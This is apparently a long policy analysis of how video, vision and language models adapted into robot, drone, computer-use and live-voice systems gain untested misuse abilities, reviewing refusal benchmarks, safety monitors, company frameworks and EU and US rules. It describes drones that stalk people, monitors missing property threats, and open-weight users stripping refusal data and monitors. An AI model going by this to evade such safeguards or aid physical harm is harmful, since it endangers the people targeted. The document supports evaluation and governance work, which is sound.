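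|---|---|---|---|
| Image or sound input | Coaching a novice through dangerous hands-on work | Materials, equipment, a workspace | Commercial models that see and hear |
| DNA or protein input | Help with designing harmful biological agents | A laboratory and the skill to make and test a design | Specialised biology models |
| Computer use | Break-ins and fraud on a large scale | Targets, accounts, a way to avoid being traced | Public agents, ordinary automation software |
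| Robot actions | Injury, damage, surveillance | A robot in the right place, often demonstrations of the task | Remote control, conventional autopilots |
| Live voice or video | Impersonating someone in conversation | A recording of that person, a way to reach the victim | Voice-cloning and face-swapping tools |
| Simulation of robot actions | Rehearsing a physical task | A real robot that behaves like the simulated one | Conventional simulators |

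Evaluators already test for the harms that abilities in the biology and computer rows could cause, although they may not test the adapted model. They have no established practice of testing for harms from the abilities in the robot row.

### Laboratories and live deception

Automated laboratory work could combine several of these conversions. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was weakest at working out why an experiment had failed, and a model watching through a camera might notice mistakes that a novice wouldn't think to describe. A robot arm could also replace some of a trained person's skill. In *Claude plays robotics*, a study from Anthropic, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) consider it already plausible to automate laboratory work with a fixed arm controlled by a language model.

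Laboratories have long used machines that carry out programmed procedures, and a text model can write the programs, so an action head adds little for routine steps. It would add most where the work needs improvised dexterity, and robots are still poor at that. The user would also need the biological materials, so controls on those materials work equally well whether a person or a machine handles them.

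Live deception needs little equipment, since anyone can already connect speech recognition, a text model and a cloned voice to hold a telephone conversation. A model that takes in and produces sound directly can answer faster and react to hesitation in the victim's voice, which makes this existing kind of fraud smoother and easier to run on many victims at once. A text-only test of persuasion would cover part of the risk, but it couldn't show whether listeners mistake the voice for a real person's.

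### Drones that follow people

Drones are cheap, mobile and already on sale, so software is a larger part of what a user lacks. Anthropic's *Project Pilot* describes Drone-Bench, a benchmark from the company Andon Labs in which a drone must find and follow a person inside an office. It has five parts: making a map from video, locating the drone on the map, flying between rooms, recognising the person, and following them. To set the baseline, Andon's staff first solved all five with the help of coding agents. Then 15 language models tried to write the software on their own.

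The best model, Claude Fable 5, reached the baseline on three of the five parts on average, and on four in its best of ten runs. On map-making, it got less than halfway to the baseline. On a real drone, it followed a person more closely than the baseline software did, but it couldn't get from room to room and once flew towards a wall it had mistaken for a doorway. An evaluator who scored only the whole mission would have recorded a failure and missed that little was left to solve.

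The baseline also shows that people with ordinary coding tools can already build such a system. A brief on OODA Loop, *AI wrote the code to make a $100 drone stalk a person*, describes a consumer drone doing this with software from widely available models. A better model removes the need for a competent engineer. The tests took place in one office, at low speed and with few people, so they are weak evidence of how such a system would perform in a crowd outdoors.

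None of this required retraining, because the model's task was to write programs, and an evaluator can test that ability in the model as released. Other developers put the model itself in the control loop. *DroneCATS*, the benchmark in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control*, lists the drone's possible actions in the prompt. With this setup, small open models navigated well but were bad at following the required procedure and at stopping, which makes them an accident risk even with a well-meaning user.

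### Knowing that something is dangerous

Most early safety tests for robots had models answer questions. Google DeepMind introduced the ASIMOV benchmark in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) to check whether models understand physical danger in realistic situations. *Gemini Robotics* (2025), the company's report on its first Gemini robot models, took the results as "initial assurances" that the safety standards of its other models carried over to the robots. Its robot reasoning model did about as well on the questions as the ordinary Gemini 2.0 Flash. But the developers had trained the robot model on similar questions, and a correct answer doesn't show that a policy will move a robot safely.

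*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) replaced the original ASIMOV benchmark with a harder version, ASIMOV-2.0. The new version includes 319 written scenarios based on hospital injury reports and 287 generated videos of accidents. In another 164 tests, the model receives a picture and a physical limit, such as the heaviest load its arm can lift, and must point to objects it can safely handle.

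GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the likely injury in an average of 92.3 percent of written scenarios. They did worse on videos, where Claude's accuracy was 27 percent lower and GPT-5's was 40 percent lower. The best score for judging how an action would change the danger was 74 percent. In the pointing test, models broke the stated limit between 38.6 and 75 percent of the time. More reasoning time helped every model. The exact scores are out of date because the models are from 2025, but these weaknesses matter for robots, which have to recognise danger through cameras and keep within their own physical limits.

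Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes several layers of protection, including safety reasoning by the model before it acts, separate systems that prevent collisions, and automated attacks that search for weaknesses.

### Whether robot policies refuse

*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested policies that control robots, using pairs of tasks that need almost the same movement but differ in whether they are dangerous. For example, putting a power bank on a tray is harmless, but putting it on a stove is a fire hazard. A robot that can do the harmless task but won't do the dangerous one is refusing, whereas a robot that fails at both may simply lack the skill.

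The team trained the policy π0 on harmless demonstrations only and ran it on a real arm, with 100 attempts for each instruction and safe substitutes for anything hazardous. It completed 46.0 percent of the harmless tasks and 39.6 percent of the dangerous ones. In the handover tasks, which used a soft mannequin in place of a baby, the figures were 89 and 82 percent. The policy carried out most of the dangerous instructions that were within its ability, although it had seen none in this training.

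In simulation, π0 completed 33 percent of the dangerous tasks but reached the point where harm was imminent in 61 percent. The gap doesn't show restraint, because the model often dropped or misplaced the object at the end. Counting only completed harm would therefore have made it look more cautious than it was.

Chen and colleagues easily added refusals by mixing in an equal number of examples in which the arm approaches the scene and then withdraws. On the real arm, completion of dangerous tasks fell to 0.4 percent, while completion of harmless tasks stayed about the same at 47.4 percent. In simulation, the model still completed a few dangerous tasks, mostly where the dangerous and harmless versions looked or sounded alike.

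Another test used a separate vision-language model as a monitor that could stop the arm. Averaged over seven kinds of hazard, the monitor caught 77 percent of dangerous tasks and wrongly stopped 10 percent of harmless ones. It missed every threat to property, such as throwing away a wallet.

Chen and colleagues suspect that action training suppresses or bypasses safety knowledge in the underlying VLM. Their evidence is indirect, because the monitor that recognised the hazards was a different, much larger model. The cause hardly matters for misuse. The refusal examples and the monitor protect customers of a company that builds and runs the robot, but someone who adapts open weights can leave both out.

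### Two models that do more together

A robot can also combine a general reasoning model that plans with a policy that controls its movements. Black Forest Labs reports that pairing FLUX 3 Action with a frontier reasoning model increased the success rate per dollar by up to 53.64 percent. This measure can rise because the robot succeeds more often or because it needs fewer expensive calls to the planner. Either would help an attacker with a fixed budget, but only a higher success rate means that the pair can do something new.

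*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) gives success rates for a similar pairing, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and the robot policy π0.5, on RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark of handling tasks. π0.5 was first fine-tuned on RoboDojo. "Notes" in the table are instructions, reference movements and code that Astra prepared in advance by studying demonstrations, with no change to its weights.

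| Setup | Success, percent | Astra tokens, millions |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 6.9 | none |
| Astra alone | 15.6 | 2.6 |
| Astra sets goals, π0.5 acts unchecked | 5.8 | 0.4 |
| Astra checks π0.5's actions, four at a time | 25.8 | 2.8 |
| Astra alone with notes | 29.7 | 9.6 |
| Astra checks π0.5's actions, with notes | 54.2 | 19.3 |

Suppose the two models' successes were independent and a user could always pick whichever would succeed. With notes, the success rate would be

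1 − (1 − 0.069)(1 − 0.297) ≈ 0.345

The pair reached 54.2 percent, so testing each model separately and combining the scores would have badly underestimated their joint performance. How the models worked together mattered as much as the models themselves, since letting π0.5 act unchecked gave a worse result than using π0.5 alone.

A gain in success per dollar needs a stated baseline, because changing the baseline can reverse the result. Without notes, Astra paired with π0.5 got about 52 percent more success per token than Astra alone, ignoring the cost of running π0.5. But when Astra worked alone and chose how many actions to send at once, it succeeded 20.0 percent of the time with 1.1 million tokens, nearly twice as much success per token as the pair.

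Pairing a robot policy with a language model doesn't always help. Berman and colleagues had language models supervise MolmoAct, a robot policy, on 40 familiar LIBERO tasks, and every pairing did worse than MolmoAct alone because the models overrode its good suggestions. On three new tasks that MolmoAct never completed alone, the strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded in a substantial share of its attempts, although each model had only 36. On the RoboLab leaderboard, OASIS WAM, a closed system that combines a VLM with a world action model, scored 39.0 percent, less than FLUX 3 Action alone.

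The planner seems to help most when the task is unfamiliar to the policy. A harmful task would often be unfamiliar, because the public recordings show mostly chores. When language models controlled the arm without a policy, they completed between 0 and 5.5 percent of the LIBERO tasks. Berman and colleagues conclude that testing a model on its own understates what it can do inside a robot system.

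Pairing a planner with a policy also means that the planner has to be the one to refuse. It can stop the whole system if it recognises a harmful request, but the policy receives only an instruction such as "pick up the bottle", which doesn't reveal the harmful purpose.

### How much concern is justified

Robots still fail at many ordinary tasks. *RoboQuest* (Liu, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) tested six frontier models on ten kinds of simulated kitchen task in which the robot first has to find something out, such as where an object is or how a container opens. The best model succeeded in 24 percent of 500 attempts, and a version of π0.5 trained on 5,000 demonstrations almost never succeeded.

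Physical machines also limit what a model can do. On real robots, GPT-6 Astra picked up and placed rigid objects in 17 of 18 attempts but failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug. Motors overheated, protective stops ended trials, and one humanoid took over an hour for a single handling task, about 90 percent of it spent waiting for the model to respond. Anthropic estimates that robots can do three-quarters of the physical tasks in US jobs, mostly in limited settings, but are cost-competitive for only 0.3 percent. An attacker could usually do the work by hand or control a machine remotely. Several capable robot policies are already public, so withholding another would change little.

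Like the RoboLab scores, though, the RoboQuest average is weak evidence about any one task an attacker might choose. The models failed mainly because they investigated poorly. When Liu and colleagues supplied the hidden information and tested each skill separately, the strongest models could perform most of the required actions. A user who already knows the missing facts can supply them too. The cost comparison also assumes that the user wants cheap labour, but a criminal may pay extra to be elsewhere when the harm occurs.

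The pace of improvement gives more reason for concern. In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), employees with no robotics expertise programmed a robot dog about twice as fast with Claude's help. In a later round, newer models could do much of the work themselves but still had trouble moving a ball precisely. On Drone-Bench, models' average performance trailed their best performance by only about six months.

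Releasing a robot policy's weights makes this harder to manage, because anyone can then connect the policy to each new planner. The combined system may become more capable even though the policy's weights never change, and a test at release would have used only the planners available then. Developers also have no agreed threshold of physical ability for deciding when to hold a policy back.

The best reply is that much of the measured progress depends on simulators that pause while the model computes. On RoboDojo, Astra averaged 55 minutes of computing on tasks whose standard limits allow 8 to 76 seconds of movement. When the same researchers kept time running in a simulated apartment while the model computed, it turned off a burner about 90 seconds after an egg had set, and the egg burned. Faster models will reduce the delay, but a robot still has to be in the right place, and it can't be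 copied and sent around the world like software or spread like a pathogen. That limits the damage any one machine can do and leaves a physical object that the police can trace.

This reply works better for robot arms and humanoids than for drones. A drone can travel to its target, is cheap enough to use in large numbers, and can watch or follow someone without a delicate grip. Its software can also run without waiting for a large model, as the baseline programs in *Project Pilot* did. If evaluators can test only one kind of physical ability before release, drone control is a better choice than household chores.

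## What developers test before release and what the rules require

Companies mostly test a model for harms that its released form is known to cause. Developers of image generators look for sexual abuse material, developers of large language models look for help with weapons and hacking, and robot developers look for accidents and unsafe instructions. Someone who turns one type of model into another may give it abilities that nobody tested for, either before the original release or after the change. Company policies and a few recent laws determine who has to test again.

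### Image and video generators

A model card hosted by NVIDIA describes how Black Forest Labs tested FLUX.1 Kontext, a 2025 image generator and editor, before release. Outside testers examined 21 versions saved during development. They tried to produce sexual images of children and intimate images of people who had not consented, using text alone and text with uploaded pictures. After a final round of outside tests, Black Forest Labs found the open-weight version more resistant to these attempts than similar open models and approved the release. The card doesn't include success rates, so readers can't tell how large the difference was.

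Black Forest Labs published more about its next generation of models, FLUX.2, in *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026). Cinder, an outside firm, tested five FLUX.2 models and rival open-weight models with nearly 4,000 prompts. Some prompts asked openly for illegal images, while others disguised the request or asked the model to combine harmless elements. Human labellers judged the results. The FLUX.2 models had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as other popular open models, and safety training had removed 77 to 98 percent of those found in earlier versions. The company's chart shows each model's vulnerability rate relative to the worst model tested, so the results are better evidence of how the models rank than of how often any model fails.

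Testing rival models the same way gives a fair estimate of marginal risk, but only for unmodified models. Black Forest Labs acknowledges that the evaluation could not directly measure robustness to fine-tuning or LoRA. It expects its safeguards to be harder to remove than those of other models, because an attacker would need more expertise, data and computing power. That may be right, but the experiments on filtered protein models give reason for doubt, because cheap fine-tuning restored nearly all the missing ability. Direct tests are also difficult here, because training a model on images of child abuse is illegal.

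None of these tests concerned movement, which became relevant with FLUX 3. Black Forest Labs' *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), a form required by EU law, describes training data for a "video, image and action prediction output model". The company put the model on the EU market on 16 July 2026. Because action prediction was part of the design, Black Forest Labs could have tested robot control before release. The form covers data sources, copyright and illegal content, but not safety tests.

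A safety report for FLUX 3 like the one for FLUX.2 is hard to find, but that does not prove Black Forest Labs skipped testing. ActiveFence, another testing firm, describes working for Black Forest Labs before major updates and launches, so the company may well test more than it publishes.

Google (2026) lists child safety, dangerous content, sexual content and medical information among the risks it tries to reduce in multimodal outputs. Tests for these risks suit a video generator whose users watch the videos, but they don't measure how well the model's internal features could guide a robot arm.

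The robot developers discussed earlier have published other kinds of results. Google DeepMind tested whether its Gemini Robotics models recognise physical danger, while Black Forest Labs and Runway reported how often FLUX 3 Action and Praxis-1 complete everyday tasks. A success rate on RoboLab measures capability, but the companies publish it to show that their robots are useful.

### OpenAI's rules for testing again

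OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI adds an area only if it could plausibly lead to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be measurable, impossible with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A household robot injuring someone would fall far below the severity threshold. An attack with large numbers of drones might be severe enough, but an attacker could already buy and program drones in 2021.

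One of OpenAI's biology thresholds describes an adapted system. A model reaches the "Critical" level, which is above High, if it "can be connected to tools and equipment" and complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human help. Written questions alone can't rule out that a model has reached this level, because the threshold depends partly on how well the model operates the equipment.

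Under the framework, OpenAI tries to measure what the attackers in its threat model could get from a model. It tests a version that rarely refuses, using the strongest settings and the best available scaffolds, and it fine-tunes the model if it plans to release the weights. It took this approach with gpt-oss, but only for text. OpenAI treats any single result as a lower bound because scaffolds and elicitation methods keep improving.

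The rules on when to test again are looser. The framework applies to a new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold for which OpenAI doesn't already have adequate safeguards. Its examples include:

- every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release
- agents that substantially extend what AI can do
- significant changes in how people can use an existing model, such as allowing fine-tuning or releasing the weights
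- updates and distilled models with unexpectedly large gains in ability

A footnote adds that models which OpenAI fine-tunes, distils or compresses from one below the High threshold ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that their abilities have increased significantly. Fortune (2025) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who criticised the company for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, though he was happy overall to see the framework updated.

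The exemption is reasonable for a little more training on text, which barely improved gpt-oss at hacking. It is much harder to defend when a model gains a new way of acting. For example, Qwen2.5-VL-72B's low OSWorld score at release gave little indication of how far it would rise with training. A rule like this requires the test that would measure a large increase only when someone already suspects one. OpenAI nevertheless ran new tests in all three areas when it released ChatGPT agent.

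In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets legal requirements in California and the EU. Under the framework, OpenAI updates its report on a model covered by EU law if it has good reason to think that the case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. This could happen, for example, if further training materially changes what the model can do, or if OpenAI integrates the model into its own systems in a way that increases the risk. Every six months, OpenAI also considers whether to update the reports on its most capable models.

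These examples don't include a customer who connects the model to a robot, although a serious incident with that robot could lead to an update. The document is also weak on live deception. OpenAI describes its approach to harmful manipulation as exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. A model could therefore gain a convincing live voice without a pre-release test of how well it deceives people.

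OpenAI's rules are likely to change soon. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. The new version may treat fine-tuned models differently. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

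### Google and Anthropic

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) comes closer to covering adapted models. Google tries to test models with suitable scaffolding, computing time and "other augmentations" to assess the systems people are likely to build with them. An action head could count as an augmentation. But Google chooses its tests for specific threats in four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and AI research and misalignment. An evaluator following the framework might add a camera or laboratory tools to a model to test for biological risk, but would have no comparable reason to add an action head for a drone.

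Google fully assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it outside the company. It repeats the assessment for a later version only if that version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and if Google believes the change could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. To check this, Google compares the new version's origin, size, modality and general benchmark scores with those of the last version it fully assessed.

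Including modality in that comparison is important because general benchmarks can be misleading. *TwinBrainVLA* found that robot training can ruin a model's scores on questions about images. A reviewer who looked only at those scores would conclude that the model had become less capable, even though it was learning to control a robot.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is now at version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July and has sections on risk reports and their review by outside experts. Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026, so assessments of its earlier commitments may no longer apply, including its scores in the best outside review of company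 frameworks.

### An outside review

In that review, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), the AI safety organisation SaferAI scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that adopted all the best practices found in the group would have scored 54 percent.

Some of the criteria are especially relevant to adapted models. OpenAI scored 90 percent on whether a company justifies its elicitation methods as thorough enough, Anthropic and Microsoft scored 75 percent, and five companies scored zero. Anthropic scored 100 percent on how often companies promise to repeat their tests, because it set both a time interval and an amount of computing power. Naver scored 90 percent for promising new tests every three months or after a sixfold increase in performance, and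 seven companies scored 10 percent or less.

The third criterion was whether companies consider how fine-tuning, scaffolding and other later improvements could raise a model's abilities. None of the twelve companies scored above 50 percent, and seven scored 10 percent or less. Microsoft was one of the two top scorers because it had promised to reassess models at least every six months, accounting for progress in fine-tuning and tools. Reassessing on a fixed schedule can catch improvements in methods even when the model's weights haven't changed.

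Most companies also scored near zero on looking for kinds of risk they had not already identified. This may matter more for robots than any gap in elicitation, because better elicitation for biology and hacking won't reveal a danger that nobody has identified.

The reviewers scored written promises, and a company might do more or less than its document requires. They checked whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was. The twelve companies included NVIDIA but not Black Forest Labs or Runway, so the review covers only part of the industry that makes robot policies.

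### The European rules

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has imposed two levels of duties on developers of general-purpose AI models. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, the first level normally applies to a model trained with more than 10²³ computing operations if it can generate language or turn text into images or video. This includes large video generators, whose developers must provide technical documentation, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some exceptions for open models.

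The second level applies to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of these models must also evaluate them and reduce the risks. They can show that they comply by following the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice. Black Forest Labs has signed the Code, but the safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. The company's summary for FLUX 3 doesn't include the amount of computing power used in training, so readers can't tell from it whether the stricter duties apply.

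METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a company might put the safety chapter into practice. A developer must always assess four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It must also consider other risks that arise from a particular model's abilities. A developer could add physical harm from robots, which is not one of the four.

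In METR's example, the developer uses the best available elicitation. It runs lighter tests after each stage of later training and before it gives the model new tools or other abilities. It does a full assessment before putting the model on the market, and again whenever the model's abilities, or the ways people can use it, change materially. Adding an action head would clearly be such a change. METR chose some of these test points itself, and the example is not law.

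Developers can do less if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed. In METR's example, such a model is exempt from the full reassessment every six months. The Code lets a developer claim this only if the new model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks and has no known differences that could foreseeably increase the risk. A robot policy could easily pass the benchmark condition, because a text benchmark doesn't measure robot skill. The developer would then have to recognise the new output as a relevant difference.

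Responsibility depends heavily on who makes the change. According to guidelines that METR quotes, later development by the original company "forms part of the same model's lifecycle rather than giving rise to new models". A company that adds robot control to its own systemic-risk model therefore still has a duty to assess that model.

Another company that modifies the model normally takes over responsibility for the result only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. For a model trained with exactly 10²⁵ operations, the limit would be about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The largest OpenCUA training run offers a useful comparison. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for each token:

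6 × 72 billion weights × 266 billion tokens ≈ 1.1 × 10²³ operations

This is about 3 percent of the limit, yet the run turned a model that could barely operate a computer into a fairly capable agent. Computing power is a poor measure of how much an adaptation changes what a model can do. The rule does protect small companies from heavy duties when they make minor changes, and it makes sense for ordinary fine-tuning.

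### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later training by the same developer. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The SaferAI reviewers note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own framework.

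New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers above the same revenue level will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. A first violation can cost up to $1 million.

Both laws let companies decide much of what their frameworks contain. GovAI observes that company frameworks served as a foundation for these laws and for the EU's rules. But a company that promises to repeat its tests only "as appropriate" gives regulators little to enforce. If its framework doesn't mention new modalities, California's requirement to follow the framework won't force the company to test them.

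California's definition of catastrophe is broad enough to cover harm caused by robots. OpenAI's legal document describes the risks as more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, and includes autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault or theft if a person did it. An attack with many drones could meet that description, although it would kill far fewer than the thousands of people specified in the Preparedness Framework.

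The limit on computing power, however, excludes almost every current robot policy. By the same rule of thumb, a model with 27 billion weights, the size of Praxis-1, would need more than 600 trillion tokens of training to reach 10²⁶ operations. A robot system could still use a covered model as its planner, and that model's developer would then have duties for the planner.

### Which adapted models the rules cover

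| Adapted form | EU duties to test for systemic risk | California and New York | Company frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer adds computer use or robot control to its own largest model | Covered as part of the same model | Covered if the model and developer are large enough | OpenAI and Google test again if they expect a significant increase in ability |
| A customer fine-tunes a closed model | The customer is normally outside; the developer keeps its duties for the original | The customer is normally outside | Opening a fine-tuning service can lead OpenAI to test again |
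| Another company adds an action head to an open-weight model | Normally outside, unless it uses more than a third of the original computing power | Outside, unless its own training is large enough | The original developer may have fine-tuned the model in its tests before release |
| A developer builds a robot policy from its own video generator | Covered only if the generator counts as a systemic risk | Outside at current sizes | Depends on whether the developer has a framework and includes physical harm |

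Other laws, such as those on product safety, may apply to a finished robot. They make the manufacturer responsible for the machines it sells, so they do little about someone who downloads a control policy and installs it on a drone at home.

DreamZero shows how the gaps can add up. One company released the video generator Wan2.1, NVIDIA turned it into a robot policy using 500 hours of recordings, and anyone can now adapt that policy to another robot with perhaps another half hour of recordings. NVIDIA has a safety framework and may have assessed DreamZero under it. But at 14 billion weights, the policy is far too small to fall under the American laws, and training it on 500 hours of robot data is unlikely to have used a third of the computing power used to train Wan2.1. Whoever adapts the policy to another robot uses even less computing power, but is the only one who knows what that robot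 will be used for.

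## How a pre-release evaluation could cover adapted models

A developer can find out what its video generator could do with a robot arm by training an action head for it before release. Nobody can do this for every adaptation, so evaluators need a way to choose a few, decide how hard to try, and know when to stop. They could work in six steps:

1. List the adaptations people could plausibly make. Published recipes are the best guide, because most people who want to adapt a model will start from one.
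2. Drop the adaptations with no route to serious harm. For each of the others, choose a harmless proxy task and a capability threshold.
3. Set an adaptation budget according to who will have access to the model.
4. Run a cheap, standard adaptation that uses only part of the budget.
5. Repeat it with different amounts of training data, and plot success against data.
6. If the curve comes near the threshold within the budget, escalate by spending the full budget and trying better methods.

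Developers already do some of this for text models. Researchers have proposed other parts, and the rest is inference from the experiments described so far.

| Part of the procedure | Status |
|---|---|
| Choosing threats and proxy tasks | Existing practice, but rarely for physical harm |
| Matching the budget to likely attackers | Existing practice for text models, as with gpt-oss |
| Listing adaptations to new modalities | Inference |
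| Standard adaptations and learning curves | Routine in robotics research; their use as a safety test is inference |
| Safety buffers below a threshold | Existing practice for other abilities |
| Deep access for outside evaluators, staged release | Proposed by researchers, with limited use so far |
| Retesting at fixed intervals | Existing practice at a few companies |
| Retesting when adaptation methods improve | Mostly inference |

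### Setting the budget

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind aim to match the effort a motivated attacker would put into elicitation, though they acknowledge that the right amount "remains an open question". They think exceeding that effort would probably be too cautious and a poor use of safety researchers' time.

An evaluation can match an attacker's resources only if the developer says what those resources are. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes one company's rule that its elicitation resources should reflect those of the actors in its threat models. The reviewers asked for more detail about those resources. A usable description would state the number of demonstrations, the computing power and the months of skilled work. It should also assume the attacker already has everything public, including trained policies such as DreamZero.

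The budget also depends on the kind of access people will have.

| Access | What an outsider can build | Budget to assume | What the developer can do later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Any adapter, up to full retraining | That of the best-funded attacker in the threat model | Nothing about copies already downloaded |
| Fine-tuning service | New outputs written as text, such as clicks or motor codes | The largest training job the service accepts | Inspect data, retest, close accounts |
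| Prompts only | Software that turns the model's answers into actions | Skilled engineering, plus other models trained separately | Filter requests, withdraw the model |

Prompt-only access is enough for someone to build a computer-use framework around a language model, and it can be enough to help control a robot with a video generator. In *Veo-Act*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) sent a camera image and an instruction to Veo 3.1, a closed video generator from Google. An inverse dynamics model turned the resulting video into movements for an arm with a robotic hand, and the robot policy π0.5 took over near the object. Over 228 simulated and real attempts, many with distracting objects meant to confuse π0.5, success rose from 45 percent with π0.5 alone to 80 percent with the combined system. The team needed π0.5 because movements recovered from video were unreliable once the hand touched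 something.

Other researchers also treat the video generator as a black box. *CASTER* (2026) assumes access only to a generator's outputs, with no demonstrations of the task. *TC-IDM* (2026) reports that a system for converting generated video into robot movements had an average success rate of 61 percent, and 78 percent on easy tasks. Keeping the weights closed therefore prevents the most thorough adaptations, but others remain possible and some are worth testing.

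### Looking for warning signs in the released model

Adapting a model can take weeks, so a quick test of the released form would be useful if it showed which adaptations to try first.

An evaluation could give a video generator visual problems and check its answers in the video. *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's Veo 3 this way, without training it for any of the tasks. The researchers supplied a starting image and an instruction, such as to slide a red circle through a maze without crossing the walls. The study covered 18,384 videos. The researchers judged 62 tasks by eye, using twelve videos each, and measured performance more carefully on seven. Given ten attempts at a five-by-five maze, Veo 3 found a valid path at least once 78 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for Veo 2, released about half a year earlier.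 Veo 3 did worse than chance on puzzles that involved rotating or reflecting an object.

Wiedemer and colleagues call these scores a lower bound. On one pattern-completion task, the single-attempt success rate differed by 64 percentage points between the best and worst prompts. The online service uses a language model to rewrite prompts. That model probably solved some tasks, such as sudoku, but the researchers checked that a language model alone could not reliably solve the mazes. Some of their videos showed hands manipulating objects, but they did not test any robots.

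*Dream.exe* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) directly tested the link between video generation and robot control. The researchers had eight models generate videos of a robot arm doing 101 kitchen tasks, extracted the arm's path from each video, and ran it in a simulator. Veo 3.1's videos scored highest for following instructions, but the simulated arm completed only 3.3 percent of the easiest tasks and 6.9 percent of all tasks using their paths. ByteDance's SeedDance 2.0 had the highest overall success rate, at 16.5 percent. The correlation between the videos' physical plausibility scores and the arm's success was −0.03.

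Some of those failures came from the conversion software. When Zhao and colleagues gave it recordings of the simulated robot doing the tasks, only 60.4 percent of the paths it extracted worked, compared with 98.1 percent when it had exact depth information. Veo 3.1 was also far more useful in the *Veo-Act* system, where a robot policy handled the final contact. A low score with one converter is therefore weak evidence about what another converter could do with the same videos.

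Asking people whether a movement would work may be a better screen than asking whether the video looks realistic. In Zhao and colleagues' study, four people rated how likely each video was to work if a robot carried it out. Calculated from the study's averages for 11 model versions, the correlation between these ratings and actual success is about 0.88. This figure is rough because several of the versions are variants of the same model. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless say that human ratings confirm their conclusion that visual quality is a poor guide to success.

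This would still only test control through a generator's videos. To forecast what the model could do after retraining, evaluators can examine its internal features. In *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance*, Dong, Tokmakov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on nine image models to predict facts available exactly from a simulator, such as each object's position and the robot's joint angles. Models with more accurate probes generally produced better robot policies in three simulators, and the pattern also held on two tasks with a real arm.

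A method from Xie, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor Alignment*, needs no training at all. It takes N recorded robot episodes and finds the k episodes most similar to each one, first by the model's features for the image and instruction, then by the path of the arm. The basic score is the average overlap between the two groups:

m = (1/Nk) Σᵢ |F(i) ∩ A(i)|

where F(i) is the group with similar features and A(i) is the group with similar arm paths. A high score means that scenes the model represents in similar ways tend to call for similar movements. Using a refined version of this score on eight VLMs before any robot training, Xie and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 with the success of the resulting policies. Scores for answering questions about images had a correlation of −0.15, in line with the failed predictors in *VLM4VLA*.

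With only eight models, the 0.68 correlation is compatible with any true correlation from just below zero to about 0.94. Xie and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.72 for six policies built from video generators, but they measured the features after robot training, so the result doesn't show whether the method could have picked out the best generators before that training. The same limitation applies to *VideoVLA* (2025), which found that a policy's good video predictions tended to accompany successful actions.

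These screens can help evaluators decide what to test first and flag high-scoring models for closer testing, but a low score doesn't show that a model is safe. Stable Video Diffusion's original features would probably have looked unpromising, yet the model became a capable policy after training on robot video.

### A worked example

The earlier example of a video generator that learns to handle laboratory equipment shows how the steps fit together. All the figures are invented. The model has 14 billion weights, which its developer plans to publish. The proxy task is to open small containers and pour coloured water between them in a simulator, and the threshold is a 50 percent success rate. The budget is that of a hypothetical attacker with two engineers for three months, $50,000 of computing, 400 demonstrations, and any public robot data and code.

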